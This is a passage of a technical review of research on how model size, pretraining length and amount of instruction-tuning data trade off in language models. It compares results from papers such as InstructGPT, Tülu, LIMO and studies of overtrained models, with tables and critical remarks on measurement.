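Yuan and colleagues conclude that pretraining loss predicts performance better than the number of parameters does. After tuning on all the human-written solutions, LLaMA 2 7B scored 41.6%, close to LLaMA 13B's 43.0%. Their pretraining losses were also close, at 1.75 and 1.73. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had reached only 34.0% after tuning on the same problems, less than LLaMA 7B. The comparison is informal because the models used different pretraining text and tokenizers.

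They also suggested that size might become the better predictor with enough tuning data. Their results only partly support this. With 110,000 solutions, the gap between the two 7-billion-parameter models shrank from 5.7 points to 2.1, as expected if pretraining differences mattered less. But LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 13B were still almost level, at 51.2% and 51.4%, despite their different sizes.

### Code and mixed training

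The results for code are harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues tuned the same three LLaMA models on up to 20,022 programming demonstrations and tested them on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. The 33-billion-parameter model improved fairly steadily, from 14.0% with 78 demonstrations to 26.8% with the full set. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 5.5% to 18.4%, but more than half of that gain came from the last fourfold increase in demonstrations. With the full set, the 13-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model (the paper lists the 13-billion-parameter model's score as 18.4% in one table and 17.1% in another).

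Dong and colleagues suggest that the largest model was better at recognizing what the training and test problems had in common, since the two sets differ in style. That is plausible, but each test score has a standard error of about three points. The 33-billion-parameter model's lead is large enough to take seriously despite that error, though the bends in the smaller models' curves are too small.

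Dong and colleagues tuned models on conversation, mathematics and code together, using about 216,000 demonstrations in total, and compared the results with tuning on each dataset separately. The largest model lost more than the smallest on MT-Bench and in code, whereas the capacity account predicts that small models should lose the most. On MT-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.1 points, the 13-billion one 0.4 and the 33-billion one 0.6. In code, the smallest model lost 3.8 percentage points and the largest 7.9. Losses in mathematics were under two points at every size.

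The capacity account predicts the opposite of these results, except in mathematics, where the differences are tiny. Conflicting examples are a better explanation. ShareGPT includes answers about code and mathematics in a different style from those in the specialized datasets. When Dong and colleagues removed about 23,000 such examples, the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose from 47.5% to 49.1%, the same as with separate tuning, and its code score rose from 14.6% to 17.7%, recovering most of the loss.

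Mixing datasets helped when data was scarce, and it helped the larger models more. With 1/256 of each dataset, adding the other two datasets to the mathematics data raised the mathematics score by 2.1 points for the smallest model, 6.5 for the middle one and 7.3 for the largest. Larger models may be better at applying what they learn from one kind of example to another. But the mixed runs had about twice as many updates, and the larger models may have needed the extra updates.

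### Logic, novel writing and ethics

In *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models*, Song, Zhou and colleagues compared ten abilities. They collected human-checked Chinese demonstrations of each, then tuned Chinese versions of LLaMA with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 1 to 1,000 demonstrations per ability. Code, biology and history improved with both more data and larger models. Creative writing improved quickly and then leveled off as data increased. Ethics and role-play scores hardly changed with data or model size.

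The scoring method limits what can be concluded from the flat curves. For questions with one correct answer, Song and colleagues checked the model's reply. For open-ended tasks, they made altered versions of a reference answer and counted a success when the model assigned the original a higher probability than every altered version. They did not grade the model's own writing on these tasks, so a model could become much better at role-play without scoring higher. Song and colleagues suggest that ethics and role-play may need training on human preferences instead of more demonstrations, but the curves could also be flat because the test missed the improvement.

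They also tried to predict which abilities would respond to model size. They tuned a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each ability, using 64 demonstrations. They called an ability complex if the model's loss on it was high and training on the other abilities did little to reduce that loss. The more complex abilities gained more from larger models. An ability's response to more data was linked to how much its demonstrations helped with the other nine. There were only ten abilities and the formulas had adjustable weights, so a good fit is not very surprising.

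A more informative test used two newer model families. It compared continuing a novel, which was expected to depend mainly on model size, with logical reasoning, which was expected to depend mainly on data.

| Model | Novel, 2,000 | Novel, 10,000 | Logic, 2,000 | Logic, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 53 | 52 | 26 | 37 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 62 | not tested | 34 | not tested |
| Baichuan2 7B | 37 | 38 | 25 | 35 |
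| Baichuan2 13B | 57 | not tested | 36 | not tested |

On the novel task, five times as much data made no difference to the 7-billion-parameter models, while the larger models scored 9 and 20 points higher. In logic, doubling the data helped about as much as nearly doubling the model size. Song and colleagues used 100 test questions per ability, which gives a standard error of almost five points, so Qwen's logic scores of 37 and 34 are effectively tied. The pattern is more convincing than any single score because it appears in both model families.

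The story-continuation result probably reflects pretraining more than tuning. Recognizing the real continuation of a story among altered ones is close to what a base model learns from ordinary text, so a larger model should do it better even before seeing any demonstrations. The result does not show that people would prefer the larger model's stories, or that more demonstrations could not improve the smaller model's.

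Song and colleagues also expanded their dataset from 10,000 demonstrations to about 40,000, mostly by adding examples of the abilities that had improved with more data. This raised the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model's score from 42.2% to 46.6% on AGIEval, a test based on human exams, given without worked examples in the prompt. The Qwen1.5 model of the same size stayed at about 69%. As in Yuan and colleagues' results, the stronger base model gained less, but here model size cannot explain the difference.

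The amount of data a single model needs can vary greatly between tasks. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an already tuned model, on 30 specialized tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. Accuracy jumped after 50 examples on some tasks but barely moved on others until the dataset was much larger. Tasks with similar accuracy before tuning could need very different amounts of data, so a larger model's higher starting score does not by itself mean it will need fewer examples.

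Je and Raffel found a better predictor in the model's gradients, which show how training on each example would change the model's parameters. When the examples the model is unsure about would change the parameters in similar ways, the task tends to need less data. The method uses only 32 labeled examples. Applying it to several sizes of the same base model would be an easy way to test whether a task's examples produce more similar gradients in larger models.

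### How much data a larger model saves

The published scores can be used to estimate roughly how much less data a larger model needs for each ability. Each row of the table below pairs a larger model with a smaller one that used more data, and the last column gives the saving per doubling of model size. The figure of 740 for mathematics is interpolated between two tested amounts.

| Ability | Larger model | Smaller model | Data saved per doubling of size |
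|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 33B with 1,344: 5.99 | 7B with 86,060: 5.88 | more than 6× |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval) | 3B with 10,000: 6.57 | 1.5B with 50,000: 4.35 | more than 5× |
| Code | 33B with 312: 18.6% | 7B with 20,022: 18.4% | about 6× |
| Mathematics | 33B with about 740: 35.9% | 7B with 7,473: 35.9% | about 3× |
| Logic | 13B with 2,000: 36 | 7B with 4,000: 35 | about 2× |
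| Continuing a novel | 14B with 2,000: 62 | 7B with 10,000: 52 | more than 5× |

The rates for conversation and code are similar to those from the better-supported scaling laws, while those for mathematics and logic are lower. In mathematics, the rate rises as the target becomes harder. To match the 49.1% that LLaMA 7B reached with 110,000 solutions, the 33-billion-parameter model would need about 3,200, a reduction of almost 5× per doubling of model size. For the OPT models that Lin and colleagues tuned on FLAN, the rate instead fell as the target became harder.

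Longer pretraining accounts for some of the saving in demonstrations in the LLaMA comparisons, since the 33-billion-parameter model was trained on about 40% more text than the 7-billion one. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models were trained on the same amount, and the larger of these two needed about half as many demonstrations in mathematics and roughly a seventh as many in conversation. In code, it gave no saving once both models had the full dataset, so the 6× in the table comes entirely from the 33-billion-parameter model.

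Saying that size replaces data is slightly misleading for conversation, because more of the same data seems unlikely to bring the 7-billion-parameter model to the MT-Bench score of 6.6 that the 33-billion-parameter model reached. The smaller model's score rose by only 0.03 when its data increased from 21,515 demonstrations to 86,060. This pattern, with models of different sizes leveling off at different scores, fits the additive scaling law better than the multiplicative one. It is also compatible with the selection account if reply quality depends mostly on the base model. A developer with a small model and plenty of chat data would then do better to change the model than to collect more chats.

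In mathematics, more data can make up for a smaller model over a useful range. LLaMA 7B trained on 110,000 solutions did better than the 33B model trained on 1,720, but worse than the 33B model trained on 6,883. At most model sizes, adding data removed roughly the same share of errors, which also fits the multiplicative law. In logic, data and model size seem even closer to interchangeable, but that evidence comes from only 100 questions and a single doubling of the data.

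These rates may not carry over to current models. When prompted, the LLaMA models solved between 11% and 57% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Morris and colleagues used started at 76%. A model that strong, whatever its size, has little left to gain from GSM8K solutions, so measuring an exchange rate for it would require harder problems.

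## Model families tuned on the same data at several sizes

Estimating an exchange rate between model size and tuning data takes many training runs, so most research groups instead tune every size in a model family on the same dataset. The larger models nearly always perform better, but on standard tests they usually improve less over their untuned versions than the small ones do. When people judge helpfulness, however, tuning can matter more than a hundredfold increase in size.

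These experiments cannot show how many examples a model needs to reach a given score, because each size supplies only one point on its data curve. In the invented example at the start, a researcher who tuned both models on 10,000 demonstrations would see scores of 50 for the small model and 62 for the large one. Assuming that extra data does not make the large model worse, it must need fewer than 10,000 to reach 50, but the researcher could not tell whether it needed 9,000 or none. Comparing these scores with those of the untuned models would give the total effect of the dataset at each size, but not the effect of the last 5,000 demonstrations.

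The one exception is when an untuned large model already beats a tuned small one, so it needs no tuning examples to match the small model's score.

### InstructGPT at three sizes

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the InstructGPT training method to GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train all three, which kept the source of feedback constant. Their labelers preferred answers from the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers.

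For these judges, seven doublings of model size did not make up for having no tuning data. But the test compared only full tuning with no tuning, so it cannot rule out that a few hundred demonstrations would have put the larger model ahead. The prompts also favored the tuned models, because customers had written them as instructions for earlier versions of InstructGPT, but the results hardly changed with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

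The same data helped the largest model most on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions meant to elicit common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both true and informative. "Full recipe" means InstructGPT itself, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning while mixing in some of the original pretraining text.

| Model | Untuned | Demonstrations only | Full recipe |
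|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.3 | 26.7 | 28.5 |
| 6 billion | 18.6 | 25.3 | 46.4 |
| 175 billion | 25.1 | 27.1 | 68.9 |

The full recipe added 9 points for the smallest model and 44 for the largest. Demonstrations alone added 7 points for the smallest and 2 for the largest, so the largest model's extra gain came from the comparisons and reinforcement learning. A larger model may encode more true answers that the reward can bring out.

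Part of the difference comes from the training recipe, though. When the researchers left out the pretraining text, the smallest model reached 52.4% and the largest 75.2%, so their gains were much closer. The prompt also mattered, since the 6-billion-parameter model gained the most with one of the three prompts that OpenAI tried.

### When tuning lowers benchmark scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model more helpful but lower its scores on standard tests. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found that the effect on test scores depended on model size. They trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and text completion. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the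 small models' scores and raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. With worked examples, the two large models scored about the same as before RLHF.

The same pattern appeared in models that Anthropic had already tuned on Python code. RLHF made the small ones worse at programming problems and the large ones somewhat better, although the feedback contained hardly any code.

The small models had disadvantages besides limited capacity, so this result may not support the capacity account. Nearly all the comparisons were between answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model was trained on few answers like the ones small models write. Bai and colleagues also found small models harder to train stably. Their multiple-choice format, which lists the options in the prompt, tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

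OpenAI's results follow a different pattern from Anthropic's on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday passage. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model improved after RLHF. When Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning without mixing in pretraining text, scores fell at all three model sizes, from 54.9% to 50.7% for the smallest and from 78.1% to 74.3% for the largest. Adding pretraining text raised all three models above their starting scores. The training method can therefore determine whether a large model's score rises or falls.

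On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, the largest of OpenAI's three models lost the least after training on demonstrations but the most after reinforcement learning. With a few worked examples in the prompt, models trained only on demonstrations lost 12, 8 and 4 points, from smallest to largest. Models that also went through reinforcement learning, without the pretraining text, lost 11, 10 and 18. The capacity account fits the losses from demonstrations but not those after reinforcement learning.

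### Tülu

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) is the most complete comparison of supervised fine-tuning across model sizes. Its Tülu models are LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters, each tuned on the same mixture of seven public datasets, about 490,000 examples in all. Each cell in the table below gives the score before and after tuning. For code, a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts works.

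| Test | 7 billion | 13 billion | 30 billion | 65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 31.5 → 44.8 | 42.3 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 57.7 | 58.7 → 59.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 10.0 → 25.0 | 14.5 → 40.5 | 36.0 → 53.0 | 50.0 → 59.0 |
| Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 33.0 → 38.5 | 39.3 → 43.3 | 49.5 → 51.9 | 58.1 → 54.4 |
| Reading in 11 languages (TyDiQA) | 38.4 → 43.5 | 43.2 → 45.6 | 55.3 → 51.9 | 56.8 → 56.6 |
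| Code (HumanEval) | 20.5 → 29.1 | 28.6 → 35.9 | 42.8 → 48.0 | 46.9 → 49.4 |

Tuning raised the average score on the five tests by 9.5 points for the smallest model and by 9.3, 4.9 and 1.6 points for the successively larger ones. The largest models had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the decline. On MMLU, tuning removed 19% of the smallest model's errors and 1% of the largest model's. On school mathematics, it removed 17%, 30%, 27% and 18% of the errors, from the smallest model to the largest, with no steady trend.

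The untuned 30-billion-parameter model beat the tuned 13-billion one on every test except mathematics. The tuned 7-billion-parameter model was slightly ahead of the untuned 13-billion one on knowledge and code, well ahead in mathematics and roughly level on the other two tests. On most of these tests, tuning on almost half a million examples improved scores about as much as doubling the model's size. In OpenAI's preference test, tuning helped more than seven doublings did. This is probably because an untuned model often fails to answer a request properly, which makes human judges unlikely to prefer it, whereas worked examples in a benchmark prompt show it what to do.

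Tülu's MMLU scores support this explanation. The table shows scores without worked examples. With five examples in the prompt, tuning raised the score by 5.5 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for the 30-billion one, but lowered it by 2.5 for the 65-billion one. Much of the gain in the table came from a better understanding of the task, which a prompt could also provide.

Some of the decline in gains may come from the two larger LLaMA models having been pretrained on more text, because the average gain fell most between 13 and 30 billion parameters, where the amount of text increased. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which were pretrained on equal amounts of text, gained almost the same. When the researchers later tuned LLaMA 2 13B, which Meta had pretrained on twice as much text as the original LLaMA 13B, the same data mixture added only 0.3 points on MMLU, compared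 with 7.0 for the original. But the average gain also fell between 30 and 65 billion parameters, where the amount of pretraining text was equal.

For open-ended requests, the researchers had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. They did not include the untuned LLaMA models, so this test measures final quality at each size but not the gain from tuning.

| Tuning data | 7 billion | 13 billion | 30 billion | 65 billion |
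|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 48.6% | 56.5% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| ShareGPT conversations only | 62.4% | 70.5% | 69.1% | 73.6% |

Judged by GPT-4's preferences, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned only on ShareGPT matches a 65-billion-parameter model tuned on the full mixture. That overstates how much the right data can help a small model, because GPT-4's preferences correlated strongly with the number of different words in an answer (0.96 across the 13-billion-parameter models tuned on different datasets). Human raters, however, preferred the 65-billion-parameter Tülu to the 7-billion-parameter one.

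The data also differed slightly between sizes. The researchers cut training examples off at 1,024 tokens for the two larger models and 2,048 for the smaller ones, perhaps to save memory. ShareGPT conversations averaged roughly 1,370 tokens, so the shorter limit removed the ends of many of them. This could be why the 30-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 13-billion one when tuned on ShareGPT alone.

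Safety followed size less closely than helpfulness did. The researchers tuned 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on 14 datasets and mixtures, then gave them prompts designed to produce hateful text. The larger model produced less of it in nine cases and more in five. After tuning on the full Tülu mixture, the rate of hateful text was 10.6% for the smaller model and 0.1% for the larger. After tuning on only the human-written datasets, it was 52% for the smaller model and 77% for the larger.

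*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) followed with a suite of models of up to 70 billion parameters, including versions trained by direct preference optimization. Both the base models and the data mixture differ from those in the earlier suite, so comparing models of different sizes across the two suites does not isolate the effect of size.

### More imitation data or a better base model

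ShareGPT and similar datasets let developers train a small model to imitate ChatGPT without paying anyone to write demonstrations. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) asked whether it was better to collect more of this data or start from a better base model. They tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 to 150 million tokens of conversations.

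Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Ratings soon stopped rising with more data but kept rising with model size. On tests of knowledge, factual questions and code, training on more conversations improved accuracy little and sometimes reduced it, while larger base models steadily did better.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style but not what it knew. Crowd workers without expertise in a subject could easily miss the errors in a confident, well-organized answer. The conclusion agrees with the selection account, since a few conversations are enough to show a model how an assistant writes.

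Wang, Ivison and colleagues' Tülu results seem to conflict with those of Gudibande and colleagues, because tuning on ShareGPT raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.3. Most of the difference comes from the prompt. Gudibande and colleagues gave their models five worked examples, and when Wang, Ivison and colleagues did the same, the gain shrank to 1.3 points (46.4 to 47.7).

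More data did help when it matched the test. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 factual questions and answers similar to those in one of their tests. Tuning on these alone greatly improved the model's accuracy, bringing it close to ChatGPT's. The lack of benefit from more data therefore applies to general conversations, not to every kind of demonstration.

The advice to invest in base models is sound for a developer with plenty of conversation data, but the study is weak evidence about the effect of size itself. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its pretraining differed from LLaMA's in much more than scale. Only the comparison between 7 and 13 billion parameters uses models from the same family. The researchers acknowledged that they used size as a proxy for base model quality.

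### Newer families

Recent comparisons mostly use Alibaba's Qwen models, which come in many sizes. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each run used the same 10,000 pairs of queries and passages and a single instruction, which was short in one set of runs and detailed in another. Choi then tested each model with ten new wordings of its instruction and measured how much its performance varied.

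In the table, the ranking score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages come near the top. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of that score over the ten wordings. Each after-tuning cell gives the result for the short instruction, then the detailed one.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.375 | 0.524, 0.502 | 0.091 | 0.027, 0.030 |
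| 4 billion | 0.638 | 0.724, 0.710 | 0.033 | 0.014, 0.015 |
| 8 billion | 0.710 | 0.741, 0.729 | 0.013 | 0.009, 0.019 |

After tuning on 10,000 examples, the 4-billion-parameter model caught up with the untuned 8-billion one, so tuning had about the same effect here as doubling the model's size. The smallest model stayed well below the untuned 4-billion one even after tuning. With the short instruction, gains shrank as size increased, from 0.15 to 0.09 to 0.03. These gains closed 24%, 24% and 11% of the gap between the untuned score and a perfect one.

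Tuning on a single instruction wording made the two smaller models much less sensitive to new wordings. The 8-billion-parameter model had little sensitivity to remove, and neither the short nor the detailed training instruction produced a change statistically distinguishable from zero. However, that model was reliably more sensitive after tuning on the detailed instruction than on the short one, a difference Choi did not find at the smaller sizes. Gemma 2 9B showed the same tendency, but Mistral 7B did not, so it would be premature to say that larger models depend more on how developers phrase the tuning data.

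All of Choi's models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures how much a specialized dataset adds to an existing assistant. The pattern could be different for raw base models.

On some tasks, gains do not shrink with size. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) reports that the same tuning data contributed roughly equally at 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters in the Qwen3.5 family. Before tuning, the models scored −0.075, +0.060 and −0.010, respectively, on the paper's main measure, a difference between two pass rates. A ranking of the tuned models on that measure would therefore mostly reflect their starting scores.

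In *A Large-Scale Chinese Knowledge Graph-Text Alignment Dataset for Benchmarking Knowledge-Grounded LLMs* (2025), researchers tuned eight base models on the same data, and the gaps between sizes and designs narrowed. Two of the weaker base models, Phi-2 and Baichuan2-7B, gained the most. Because the models come from several developers and differ in design as well as size, the narrowing is better evidence that weak models catch up on a specialized task than that small models do.

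### Learning rates and teacher models

Even with the same dataset, a comparison across model sizes is unfair if the training settings suit some sizes better than others. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, matters most. A rate that is too high for a large model can damage the model's existing abilities and make tuning seem less helpful at large sizes, while a rate that is too low for a small model will make it seem unable to learn.

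Ouyang and colleagues tuned learning rates more carefully than most. For supervised fine-tuning, they searched seven rates for their two smaller models and five for the largest, and chose a rate about half as high for the largest. For the models from which they started reinforcement learning, the best rate was highest at 6 billion parameters, about twice the rate at 1.3 billion and four times the rate at 175 billion. During reinforcement learning, limited compute allowed them to try only two rates at 175 billion parameters.

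The Tülu researchers halved the learning rate for their two larger models. Choi used one rate for every model, as did Gudibande and colleagues. O'Neill and colleagues also used a single learning rate when they found equal percentage gains at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

*Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) further trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same long reasoning examples, for ten passes at one learning rate. The largest model improved overall, though it got worse on two of the mathematics tests. The two smaller models never got back to the scores they had before this training. Small models may be unable to use such demonstrations, and the earlier failure of small Qwen models to learn from 29 worked solutions also suggests this. But the smaller models' average accuracy rose steadily throughout the ten passes, so a higher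 learning rate or longer training might have helped them. Trying several rates at each size would test this with little compute.

The source of the demonstrations can also favor one model size over another. In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model writes the answers used to train a weaker one. A small model can learn a lot from a good teacher, while a large one may already be nearly as good as the teacher, so gains could shrink with size only because the teacher was not strong enough.

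Tülu allows a rough check of whether a weak teacher explains the decline, because only three of its seven datasets contain answers from OpenAI's models. Tuning LLaMA on the other four, which are human-written, added an average of 6.5 points over the same five tests at 13 billion parameters and 1.5 at 65 billion. The full mixture added 9.3 and 1.6. Gains fell sharply with size even without the OpenAI models' answers, so a weak teacher does not explain most of the decline.

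A strong teacher doesn't guarantee a gain, either. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on training models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, reports that demonstrations from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model helped Qwen3 8B but made Qwen3.5 9B worse. The two students are almost the same size, but before this training Qwen3 8B solved 0.9% of the tasks on a standard test and Qwen3.5 9B solved 21.0%. The teacher solved 42.7%, far more than either student. Perhaps its answers disrupted methods that the newer model had already learned. Researchers who used Qwen3 for their small model and Qwen3.5 for their large one could easily mistake this difference between generations for an effect of size.

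### Released pairs and the pass@20 measure

Many developers release both the base and the instruction-tuned version of each model. Comparing them requires no training and can cover sizes that few outside researchers could afford to tune. The evidence is observational, though, because outside researchers don't control how the developer tuned each model. A developer might use human comparisons and reinforcement learning on its largest model, then train the smaller ones mainly on that model's answers. The small models would benefit from the large model's human data without having any of it in their own tuning sets. Their improvement would reflect how well distillation works, and it would be hard to define how many examples produced it.

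Munjal and colleagues made the widest recent comparison of this kind. The table shows how many percentage points higher the tuned version scored than the base version on their competition-style mathematics test. A negative number means the base version did better. The two graders are programs that check whether an answer matches the correct one.

| Model | Standard grader | Math-Verify grader |
|---|---|---|
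| Qwen3 0.6B | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM 3B | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 (1 trillion) | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The gap is generally smaller for larger models, but it is also small for the smallest model, and model family seems to matter as much as size. Tuning did not help Qwen3 8B according to either grader, although it helped the much larger Llama 3 70B according to both.

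Several large base models scored higher than their tuned versions on school mathematics. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% of the problems and the tuned version solved 91.5%. For Kimi-K2, the figures were 97.9% and 95.8%. Without worked examples, the base version led by about 30 points for most of the larger models.

All these scores use pass@20, so one correct answer in 20 attempts is enough. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

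1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

Suppose a base model has a 15% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. Its pass@20 score is 96%. A tuned model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 80%, however many attempts it gets. The tuned model is much better for anyone who wants a single answer, but the base model has the higher pass@20 score. Tuning often makes a model's answers more consistent, and pass@20 doesn't measure that.

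Munjal and colleagues sampled the base and tuned models differently, which made this advantage larger. For the base models, they started each of 20 answers with a different first word and let the model continue, which produces varied attempts. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, where a model nearly always chooses its most probable next word. Many of a tuned model's 20 attempts must have been almost identical, so its pass@20 score was probably close to its single-attempt score.

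The tuned models also had to write their answers in a strict data format, while a small helper model extracted the base models' answers from ordinary text. Tuned Qwen3 8B scored 67.9% on school mathematics without worked examples and 96.1% with eight. Such a large difference suggests that the lower score reflects trouble with the prompt or format more than an inability to do the arithmetic.

Munjal and colleagues also report that base models usually win on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, but those figures are hard to trust. The base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories. In all seven, the scores for the base version of Qwen3 0.6B with one worked example match those of Qwen3 8B with none. Different models would rarely match so exactly, so a copying error seems likely. The 0.6-billion-parameter base model also scored 93% on diagnosis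 questions but only 30% on laboratory ones. That gap could arise if the diagnosis questions have few possible answers and 20 varied guesses usually include the right one.

A model trained with RLHF can outperform its base model even when both are allowed many attempts. Bai and colleagues tried ten combinations of sampling settings on their 52-billion-parameter code model before and after RLHF, and kept the best result for each version. The RLHF version solved more problems at every number of attempts they tested, from one to 100.

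## Longer pretraining at a fixed model size

Pretraining a model of fixed size on more text usually reduces the amount of tuning data it needs, as Zhang and colleagues' fitted exponents imply. But very long pretraining can leave a small model worse after tuning, even while the base model keeps improving. Few researchers have measured this reduction in tuning data directly, because most who vary pretraining length keep the tuning data fixed.

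### Snapshots from one training run

The way to vary pretraining length that takes the least compute is to tune snapshots of a single model. Sun and Dredze (2024) did this in *Amuro & Char* with OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. They tuned each snapshot separately on four tasks, each with 6,000 training examples: summarizing news, writing questions, recognizing paraphrases, and judging whether one sentence implies another.

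The results depended on whether the base model could already do the task. On HellaSwag, the untuned model improved early in pretraining and then leveled off, and tuning did not help at any snapshot. On the sentence-implication task, the untuned model never improved, even with four worked examples in its prompt. But after tuning, snapshots with more pretraining did better, up to about 424,000 updates, so pretraining had taught the model something useful for the task that it could not use without tuning.

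The paper also states that earlier snapshots gained more from tuning than later ones. That can't be true of a task where the untuned score stays flat with more pretraining while the tuned score rises, because the gain from tuning then grows. The safer finding is that later snapshots score higher after tuning.

A later snapshot should therefore need fewer examples than an earlier one to reach the same score on such a task. Sun and Dredze did not try smaller datasets, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

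Longer pretraining also made the models less dependent on the format of the tuning data. Early snapshots did well only when the test prompt matched the format of the tuning examples, while later ones did about equally well with ordinary written instructions. A longer-pretrained model may therefore need less variety in its tuning prompts. Larger versions of Flan-T5 did not reliably show this benefit.

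### Two Qwen generations and 817 examples

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, both with 32 billion parameters and the same architecture. They tuned both on the same 817 difficult mathematics problems with long worked solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high school students, and on MATH500, a broader set of competition problems. The last row is for the newer model tuned on a much larger public dataset instead.

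| Model and tuning data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, 817 examples | 10.0 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no further tuning | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 817 examples | 57.1 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 100,000 NuminaMath examples | 6.5 | 59.2 |

The newer model, without training on any of the 817 examples, beat the older one trained on all of them. Ye and colleagues conclude that the number of examples a model needs for a reasoning task depends on how much relevant knowledge it gained in pretraining, not on how hard the task is.

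The comparison fits that conclusion but is weak evidence about the effect of pretraining length. Ye and colleagues describe the main change between the generations as better pretraining data, particularly for mathematics and code. Alibaba had already tuned both models for chat, so differences in that tuning could explain some of the gap. The demonstrations probably also suited the newer model better, because some of the candidate solutions came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct itself and from versions of it tuned on its own output. Without the older model's scores before tuning on the 817 examples, there is no way to tell how much they helped it.

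The count of 817 also applies only to this kind of demonstration. Training on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions made the newer model worse than no further training at all. Ye and colleagues also varied the quality of the solutions to a fixed set of 500 problems. The best solutions led to an AIME score about 15 points higher than the worst.

### When longer pretraining hurts

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that the benefit of longer pretraining can reverse. They tuned snapshots of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. For each snapshot, they chose the learning rate that gave the best instruction following. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after tuning, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token snapshot, and about 2% lower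 on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its scores had dropped to the level of a snapshot pretrained on half as much text.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the difference is only 2 or 3%. They averaged each result over three tuning runs, but all the snapshots came from a single pretraining run. They also kept the tuning data fixed, so the experiment does not show whether extra demonstrations would have closed the gap. If the tuning updates cause the damage, more demonstrations might even widen the gap.

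The decline did not affect every ability. When the researchers tuned the same snapshots to answer questions about images, scores on that task kept rising with pretraining length, but scores on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so later snapshots of a run have both more training and a lower learning rate than earlier ones. Springer and colleagues removed the learning rate difference by giving every small model its own full schedule, ending at a learning rate of zero.

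They then added random noise to the finished models' parameters and measured how much worse the models became at predicting web text. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. At first, the base model improved faster than the damage grew, so longer pretraining still improved the noisy models. Past a certain point, the damage grew faster and the noisy models got worse. With more noise, that point came earlier in pretraining.

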